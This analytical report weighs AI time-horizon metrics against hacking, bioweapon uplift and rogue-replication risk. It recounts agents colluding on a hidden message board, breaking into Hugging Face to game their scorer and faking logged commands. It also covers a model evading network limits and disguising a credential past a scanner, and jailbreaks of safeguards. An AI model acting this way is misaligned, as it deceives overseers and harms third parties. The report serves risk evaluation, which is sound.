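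Two other studies used METR's method. The first, from June 2025, combined five hacking benchmarks and gave each model a single attempt. Peters (2025) looks back on it in *Extending cyber task horizons*. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran the later study with ten professional security experts, and The Decoder describes it in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

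| Study | Success rate | Doubling time | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 6 minutes, best models |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 16 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Lyptus Research, via The Decoder | 50% | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | About 3 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex |
| METR, general tasks, November 2026 | 50% | 3.6 months | About 40 hours, best models |

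Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks and about three on Lyptus's. Some of that gap comes from how much computing the evaluators paid for. Lyptus limited each attempt to two million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. When it gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens on the tasks it had failed, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the results. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. This slightly overstates the effect of the extra tokens, since the model also got a second chance at the failed tasks. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, also found that models succeed more often when evaluators let them use more tokens. A hacking horizon therefore depends partly on the tester's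 budget, which a well-funded attacker may exceed.

AISI's test has also become too easy. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and always completed the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Its tasks can show that hacking horizons have grown past several hours, but not how close those horizons are to a month.

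The time a task takes a human could be a poor measure of how hard it is to hack something, since hacking depends so much on rare knowledge. AISI also grades tasks by the skill they require, which provides a partial check. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them a year later. Models also became able to complete longer tasks over the same period, so the two measures rose together, at least in this field.

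### The hacking tasks inside METR's test

METR's general horizon partly measures hacking, because its main task collection, HCAST, includes security contests. In these contests, a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed program or system to recover hidden text.

Security contests affect the measured horizons more than their number suggests. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, points out that the best models' horizons that year lay between one and four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Most HCAST tasks of about that length were security contests or machine learning problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but at none of the six between two and four hours, most of which were security contests. The critique suggests that Anthropic may have been wary of training its model to hack. If that's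 right, a safety decision lowered a score that people were reading as general ability. Training a model heavily on security work would raise the score.

A researcher on METR's 2025 paper disagreed with some of the critique but accepted this part, ranking the small number and narrow range of tasks among the top reasons people overrate time horizons.

The overlap creates a correlation even where there is no real link. Suppose security tasks make up a share *w* of a model's score, and skill at hacking has nothing to do with skill at the other tasks. If both skills vary equally between models, the correlation between the total score and hacking skill is

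$$r = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}}$$

The score's correlation with hacking ability is 0.32 if security tasks make up a quarter of the score and 0.71 if they make up half. A plot of METR's horizons against hacking ability would then slope upward, even though a model's performance on ordinary software tasks would not help predict whether it could hack.

A second problem is that nearly every AI ability has improved since 2019, so any two of them will rise together across models from different years. The similar growth rates that AISI and METR found are therefore weak evidence that one ability predicts the other. A better test would be to recalculate METR's horizons without the security contests and then check whether, among models released at about the same time, those with longer horizons were better at hacking.

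### From a weak network to a hardened one

Breaking one program is a small part of a real attack. An intruder also has to move between machines, and Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* estimates that a complete operation can take an expert weeks or months. AISI tests models on such operations with cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must take over from start to finish.

The Last Ones, a weakly defended network of around 20 machines, was the first range that a model completed. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a network that controls industrial equipment. Zero Energy, the hardest range, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research.

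| Model | Range | Runs in which it took over the network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10, or 3 of 10 in a later report |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
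| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the lower figure for GPT-5.5, and AISI later gave the higher one.

AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a human 20 hours, so we can compare the results with what time horizons predict. On METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.6's general horizon of 12 hours predicts that it would complete a 20-hour task about 39% of the time, and its hacking horizon of about three hours predicts roughly 16%. The model never completed the range, and got through 16 of the 32 steps on average. The hacking horizon gave the closer prediction, but this is only one task. AISI also allowed up to 100 million tokens, which should have favored the model.

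Zero Energy was a much harder test than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it had stronger security controls and no route that its builders had deliberately left open. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the range took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected it to last a lot longer. Both models did original security research and made their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its earlier ranges.

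Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
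- AISI had disabled one of Windows' built-in defenses because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users, which is unusual for a company today.

The configuration mistake is the most awkward of these because it removed a stage of the attack, so AISI can't tell from these runs how often the models would have got in from outside.

Zero Energy is also hard to place on METR's scale. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, but these figures measure the AI's time, not a person's. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 needed about ten minutes for a task that AISI thought would take an expert 12 hours, which makes it about 70 times as fast. If GPT-6.2 Astra was also 70 times as fast as a person on Zero Energy, the attack would amount to more than six months of human work.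 If it was only three times as fast, the attack would amount to a little over a week of work, so the two estimates fall on either side of a month.

The 23 successes at one task also don't show that these models can reliably carry out attacks of this length, since an AI system that succeeds at a task once tends to succeed at it again. Even if Zero Energy would take a person a month, a 40-hour model has a 23% chance on such a task by METR's curve, so it wouldn't be strange if the models could do the first one AISI built.

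The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, does stand out. The two generations were close on Irregular's shorter tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time at simulated network attacks and 85% at finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on both. Modest improvements on single steps can make a large difference to a long attack. This is some of the better evidence that length itself matters in hacking, and that tests of short tasks can miss a very important change.

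### Break-ins at real companies

In 2026, models also got into systems that nobody had built for them to attack. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July worked together. In an incident of its own, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that these actions affected real people and organizations, though AISI knew of no actual harm.

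These incidents show that models can break into real networks as well as the artificial ones in cyber ranges. They don't show that models can beat strong defenses, because in most of the summer's cases the models got in by basic means, such as exposed login details. It would also help to know how many other real systems the models tried and failed to enter.

They also suggest that messiness doesn't always make real work harder than benchmarks. In a break-in, the mess is in the victim's systems, where forgotten passwords and old software help the intruder. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't get through Zero Energy, yet it was one of the two models in AISI's incident. Many real organizations are probably easier targets than a range that specialists spent five months securing.

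The length of an attack also depends on what earlier attackers have done. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, saw one model use the progress another model had made against a target, which saved it time and money. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* warns that systems that have been only partly repaired may be vulnerable to this. An attack that would take an expert a month from scratch might take a few hours on a network someone else has already broken into.

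Criminals have begun to benefit from AI. In September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. AI was making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get.

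### Before a month, at least against weak targets

Recent results suggest that a one-month horizon would come too late to be the first warning of dangerous hacking. Claude Mythos Preview took over a weakly defended network in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened one by November, when the longest horizons were about 40 hours. Based on METR's figures, horizons will reach a month in about mid-2027 at the earliest.

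Hacking horizons would have given an even later warning. If they doubled every 5.7 months from about three hours in February 2026, they would reach a month in the autumn of 2028, or around the end of 2027 if the starting point were the 10.5 hours that GPT-5.3 Codex managed with more tokens. Both dates may be too late, because AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above its trend, but they show that a trend line would have offered little reassurance.

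People who think catastrophic danger starts at a one-month horizon can fairly reply that nobody has demonstrated an attack on a catastrophic scale. Taking over one small simulated network falls far short of disabling a country's power supply, and if a full operation takes an expert weeks or months, AI could still become able to run one alone at roughly a one-month horizon. But OpenAI's own threshold came before that horizon. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. It has given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support it for both models.

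The evidence best supports the view that danger comes early, especially its argument about attacks that need few resources and hit weak targets. The attacks that the NCSC described don't need the best models, though they are ordinary crimes rather than catastrophes. By Lyptus's measure, the open model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models, which at that doubling time means its horizon was half as long.

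People who think benchmarks overstate danger are right that cyber ranges leave out a lot and that most of the summer's break-ins needed little skill. But their view is harder to reconcile with the fact that the break-ins happened at all, because slow adoption does not protect against an intruder.

### What happens when someone fights back

The evidence on defended targets is thin and partly contradictory. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of systems, but never successfully attacked a fully hardened target. Yet the same model beat Zero Energy, which AISI called hardened, every time. The two groups may define "hardened" differently, and the missing defenders and the configuration mistake could explain much of the difference.

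GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52% of Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the newer Astra was better at breaking in. If that pattern continues, time horizons could keep growing while attacks on closely monitored networks improve much more slowly. AISI's earlier ranges couldn't have detected this difference because they had no penalty for setting off an alarm.

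Automated defense might help. In *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, Alias Robotics, which develops AI security tools, tested an automated defender that could change the network's rules during attacks by AI. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup. The company stands to benefit from this result, and a 55% success rate would still be alarming for a hospital. Most organizations also can't give an automated defender that much control over their networks. The NCSC's David Chismon argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as easily as attackers can, and he expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result.

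AISI says it is adding active defenses to its ranges, and RAND wants other evaluators to do the same. The most useful experiment would be to run the same model against the same network with and without a team trying to stop it, and record how long the model went undetected. That experiment would still leave out attackers who work with an AI. AISI didn't measure how much GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra could help a skilled person, who might take care of evading detection and leave the rest to the model.

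## Biological weapons and operating outside human control

An AI can carry out a cyberattack entirely on computers, but making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work, which a person has to do. An AI operating outside human control has to keep running while people try to shut it down. A time horizon is a poor guide to how well a person will carry out an AI's advice or how long an AI would last against determined opponents.

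### Biological weapons: doing the work or helping with it

An AI can complete a step by itself, such as designing a piece of DNA on a computer, or it can give uplift, which means helping a person complete a step they would otherwise have got wrong. Time horizons measure only what an AI can complete by itself. An AI that can do a month's worth of programming still can't do physical lab work, such as using a pipette.

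AI is taking over more of the computer work in biological design. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that carry out some of this work themselves, whereas older models could only explain to a person how to use the design software. Experts can use these agents to test far more designs than before, so AI could make the most skilled people more dangerous as well as helping beginners.

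Longer horizons probably matter for this design work. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the models could look up the DNA sequences a design needed but struggled to complete the whole design. For example, they might join the sequences in the wrong order. AI systems with longer horizons tend to make fewer such mistakes.

### The safeguards of 2025

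Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with stronger protections than any earlier Claude model, meant mainly to stop people from using it to make biological and similar weapons. OpenAI first applied its own higher tier of biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, and then to GPT-5 on August 7. The table gives METR's horizons for models released around that time, from the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*.

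| Model | 50% time horizon | Did the developer apply its higher tier of biological safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68 minutes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80 minutes | Yes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | No |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | Yes |

Both companies took these steps as precautions. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. So when models' time horizons were about one to two hours, the companies could already no longer rely on their tests for reassurance.

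Time horizons would have been a bad basis for these decisions. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on the same day, and their horizons differ by only 12 minutes, far less than METR's margin of error. But in Anthropic's uplift trial, the uplift was 2.53-fold for Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

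Safeguards have made misuse harder without preventing it. UK AISI tried to get answers to forbidden biology questions from two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the older system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the newer one's. AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. Open models are even harder to safeguard, because anyone who downloads one can cheaply train it to stop refusing.

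### Novices in a laboratory

The largest test of uplift in a real laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An earlier laboratory trial by Anthropic found no uplift, but it had only eight participants.

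In the new trial, about half of the participants could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, both groups used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. They had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, almost what METR counts as a month of work.

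Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. But AI seemed to help people get further, as the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

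Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models, but poor evidence against a modest one. Fewer people finished than its designers had expected (19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group), so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

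The result surprised many people because models had done so well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's organizers (METR, 2026). One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing or watching. Someone can read that a change in shape is a sign of unhealthy cells and still not recognize it through a microscope. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But people had expected the need for tacit knowledge to make growing cells hard too, and more than half of the internet group managed it.

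Bad advice also seems to have held people back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the central tasks. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. The notebooks show that only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

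The chance of completing this task is the product of two others:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{right plan}) \times P(\text{carrying it out})$$

For these 60 people, that is 48% times 41%, or 20%. If AI had given everyone a correct plan, and all had been equally skilled with their hands, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because the people who chose wrongly may also have been less skilled. Even perfect advice could at most have about doubled the number of successes, because more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed at the bench.

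Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. A new trial could therefore find more uplift. SecureBio, the biosecurity group where some of these researchers work, also thinks people rely too much on attackers' lack of experience. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. The 12 successes give this some support, since the people who achieved them had almost no training.

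But the trial also left out some of the hardest parts. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to get the equipment and materials and carry out the whole project, probably in secret.

AI helps far more when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on biology questions and coding problems. Those with AI answered more than 17% correctly, while those with only the internet answered about 5% correctly. The study's headline figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold.

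On a virology test in that study, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that virologists had scored 22% on the test, answering questions in their own fields, and the leading AI model 44%. If the scores are comparable, a novice with AI can outscore an expert on the test but still do much worse than a model working alone, possibly because a person can ask the model the wrong question or reject a right answer.

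Writing a laboratory plan is a test somewhere between a quiz and an experiment. In UK AISI's tests, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus if they could use AI. AISI also says that in its laboratory studies, novices who used AI more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link. It is hard to say why the results differ because AISI has published few details of its laboratory studies.

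The newest trial, reported in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), is too small to support firm conclusions. It gave 20 novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Half used Reflection's model, Beam, and half used Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten people using Beam and eight of the ten using Kimi K3 scored zero, so the whole difference comes from three people. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model helped.

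A large uplift in the laboratory wouldn't raise the risk of an attack by the same factor, because most people who could follow a protocol have no wish to hurt anyone. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat of the 153-person trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

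For most of the 153-person trial, participants had access to models with time horizons of about an hour and a half. By November 2026 the best models had time horizons of about 40 hours, but nobody can tell from that increase how much more a novice would now get done in the laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials of more capable models, which should give a better answer.

### Rogue replication: what an AI would need

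With biological weapons, a person does the physical work rather than the AI. In rogue replication nobody helps the AI, so its time horizon might matter more. In METR's threat model, the AI must get the resources it needs to run, keep them and avoid shutdown while people try to stop it. Some of this work closely resembles the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons.

| Requirement | What the AI has to do | Resemblance to a long software task |
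|---|---|---|
| Income | Earn or steal money and get past identity checks | Partial, since it could write software to sell but would also face customers and fraud teams |
| Computers | Rent or hijack machines and get copies of itself running on them | Close |
| Avoiding shutdown | Notice threats, hide and move in time | Slight |
| Withstanding adversaries | Outlast police, cloud companies and others who change tactics | Almost none |

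In its November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed tasks it thought would take an expert more than 20 hours. One was to set up a system that runs a language model and keeps working when the hardware fails. A rogue AI would need something very similar. On METR's curve, an AI with a 40-hour horizon would complete a 20-hour task nearly two-thirds of the time, so it could probably do this part.

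An agent's ability to earn an income is harder to judge from software tests. METR noted that agents able to do many hour-long coding tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Those agents are now old, but their mistakes show that an agent can be good at programming and still bad at running a small business.

A simple model shows why opponents matter so much. Suppose each copy of the AI earns a profit *r* per day after paying for its computers, survives for *L* days on average, and needs an amount *C* to start another copy. The average number of new copies that each one can pay for is

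$$R = \frac{rL}{C}$$

The number of copies grows if *R* is above one and falls toward zero if it is below one. With a profit of $50 a day and a starting cost of $1,000, each copy has to survive for 20 days to replace itself. Better software skills could raise the profit and lower the starting cost, but how long a copy lasts depends largely on the people trying to find it and shut it down. If they find copies twice as fast, each copy has to earn twice as much per day to keep *R* the same.

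METR expected that an AI in this position would need to be much more reliable at much more complex operations. It thought replication was very unlikely for models with a time horizon below 20 hours. The best models have since passed that level.

### Tests of the separate parts

UK AISI tests parts of this ability with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of tasks such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. On the 11 evaluations AISI tracks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. AISI found that the models were best at getting money and computers, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them.

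That result complicates relying on time horizons, because copying a model onto new machines looks more like a long software task than getting money does. The simplified tests of getting money and passing identity checks may just have been short. If so, longer horizons should have made models better at copying themselves since then, and the 2025 scores will be well out of date.

For RepliBench, UK AISI used simulated payment companies and cloud providers where it could, and it didn't ask models to carry out the whole replication process. It therefore says that a model that can't do all the parts probably can't replicate, but a model that can do each part might still fail to put them together. A real attempt would require the model to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

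METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at a related danger inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR calls it a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. Such agents could use their developer's computers, so they wouldn't need an income, but the developer could investigate them and turn the machines off.

METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. It found the agents much weaker at stealth and at predicting an opponent's actions than at engineering. Those weaknesses matter most for the last two rows of the table above. METR also expected harder-to-stop rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within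 months.

One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But people could read everything a model of that time wrote while it reasoned, whereas nobody was reading the researcher's notes. If the software had also monitored those notes, it would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

### The attack on Hugging Face

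In July 2026, four months after METR's assessment period, a large group of OpenAI's agents began working together without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, reconstructs what they did. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

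On July 8, OpenAI started an experiment that gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some exercises were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on these started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared system for installing software, and found that they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents joined this message board, and by July 13 they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

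The agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked, hoping to find a general way to fool it. On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board before then quickly joined in. They recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they thought it would help the group.

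The agents divided up the work much as people might. One coordinator sent out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed work on to others. The agents made rules about who owned a piece of work and who could veto a change, but these sometimes broke down into conflict. Some agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, so that the others could learn from the result. An agent working alone couldn't have done this without sacrificing its only attempt.

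METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached by itself. This matters for the claim about month-long tasks because METR measures the horizon of one agent at a time. Notes stayed on the board after the agents that wrote them had stopped, so a new agent could pick up a project days after it began. A large group may therefore be able to do more than one would expect from its members' individual horizons.

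The group also wasted a lot of effort. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their exercises, but they didn't use this method because they believed the scoring system would check how they had got the answer. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so they could have cheated successfully almost from the start. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the check they imagined, and broke into another company in the process. Having so many agents didn't correct the mistake, perhaps because so many of them were copies of the same few models.

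The attack is much weaker evidence about lasting independence. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense. Early on July 12, a large share of their runs ended at the same time, including all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR doesn't know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because the agents had found little about the scoring. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13.

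The agents did obtain some outside resources, including someone else's rented computing environment, which they used to reach the internet. METR's main findings don't involve agents earning money or copying themselves to other companies' computers. These agents faced few of the requirements in METR's threat model, most of which apply to an AI that needs to do those things.

The agents' attempts at concealment are more worrying. In about 7% of the records, agents had faked actions, so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. The fakes METR found were small tests, and in the cases it saw, they were meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But METR can't rule out that it missed better fakes, and an AI trying to avoid shutdown could use the same skill to deceive the people watching it.

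Stopping these agents didn't end the problem either. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and that agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. METR's investigation didn't cover either of these, or examine whether agents would do something worse under other circumstances. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

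### A model that doesn't give up

A week after Hugging Face cut the agents off, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new failures in a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff limited access to it and saw behavior that its existing evaluations had missed.

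In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the exercise's instructions said to post them on a public website, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it off the public internet. Earlier models had given up on that step. A model that quits after ten minutes is unlikely to find a gap that takes an hour of searching, so a more persistent model can make old security inadequate even if it is no better at hacking.

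In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential, and the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, which is a problem for safeguards that approve or block one action at a time.

OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. These results are encouraging, but the monitor can pause a model only while it is running on computers that OpenAI controls.

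## How task length has been used to judge whether a model is safe

Eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR used time horizons to argue that OpenAI's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe soon. It measured one model's horizon, projected the longest horizon OpenAI's models could plausibly reach within six months, and checked whether that would still be too short for the harms it worried about.

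METR looks ahead because a model can do harm inside a company before anyone releases it, and by the time METR has tested one model, the developer may already be using a better one. Using an upper limit means METR doesn't have to know exactly how long a horizon an AI needs to be dangerous, as long as it is confident that even the worst case is below that level.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

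METR had reasoned similarly about GPT-5 in August 2025. It used an AI to search GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI also answered a new checklist of questions meant to show whether METR's results could be misleading. METR concluded that further "incremental" development was very unlikely to lead to a tenfold speed-up of AI researchers or to rogue replication.

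By "incremental", METR meant an improvement no bigger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. Those models had horizons of 92 and 137 minutes, so another step of the same proportion would reach about 3.4 hours. METR later saw that saying the next model will be safe if the improvement is small doesn't tell anyone whether the improvement will be small, so its next assessment covered a fixed period of six months.

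That assessment, in November 2025, was of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR measured a horizon of two hours and 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to five hours and 50 minutes. It then resampled its data many times to get a range of estimates for the model's horizon and for the growth rate of OpenAI's models. METR projected each sample forward to April 2026, adding 60 days of growth in case OpenAI had been using equally capable models for that long before the release. Its worst case was the 97.5th percentile of these projections, a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes.

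A simpler calculation gives a feel for the numbers:

$$h_{\text{future}} = h_{\text{now}} \times 2^{(T+s)/D}$$

Here *T* is the time until the forecast date (about five months), *s* is the two-month allowance for unreleased models, and *D* is the doubling time.

| Starting horizon | If horizons double every seven months | If they double every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 42 minutes, the central estimate | 5.4 hours | 9.1 hours |
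| 5 hours 50 minutes, the top of the interval | 11.7 hours | 19.6 hours |

METR's worst case is lower than the most extreme figure here because few samples combine a very long starting horizon with very fast growth. METR thought most ways of making the projection would give less than 20 hours, and used that as its upper limit.

An AI with a 20-hour horizon would fail at least half of the tasks that take a skilled software engineer longer than that. METR's examples of such tasks included rebuilding a Flash video game just by interacting with it and writing an efficient program that plays ultimate tic-tac-toe perfectly. If the AI's 80% horizon were a quarter as long, it would also fail more than one in five day-long tasks. METR judged such an AI too unreliable to do nearly all of a company's engineering with little oversight, or to keep itself running while police and fraud investigators looked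 for it.

METR said that a 20-hour horizon was too short for either danger, but didn't say at what horizon either would begin. Its conclusion is equally consistent with danger starting at 25 hours or at month-long tasks, which are more than eight times as long as 20-hour ones.

### What METR had to assume

The measured horizon could have been too low, so METR recalculated it in ways that favored the model. METR had marked 14 attempts as failures because the model cheated, and counting those as successes raised the horizon to about three hours and 50 minutes. When METR instead left out seven tasks that seemed faulty, the horizon rose to three hours and 28 minutes. Making both changes raised it to five hours and 15 minutes, which METR said still seemed far from concerning.

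That is true of the model itself, but less clearly of the projection. METR's worst case was about five times its measured horizon. Five times the higher figure of five and a quarter hours is about 26 hours, which is over the limit. METR had good reasons to prefer the lower figure, since cheating doesn't show that a model can do a task, and looking for faults only in tasks the model failed is bound to raise its score. Still, the conclusion had less room for error than a horizon of under three hours might suggest.

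METR also gave the model two software projects that it thought would take a skilled person more than 20 hours each, and had people grade the results. The model failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had.

Other assumptions depended largely on OpenAI.

| What METR assumed | Why METR believed it |
|---|---|
| The model wasn't hiding its abilities | OpenAI said it hadn't suppressed them or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and METR found no sign of hiding in 81 records of the model's reasoning |
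| METR had the tools and evidence it needed | OpenAI said it had shared any method known to improve performance drastically and knew of nothing that contradicted METR's main results |
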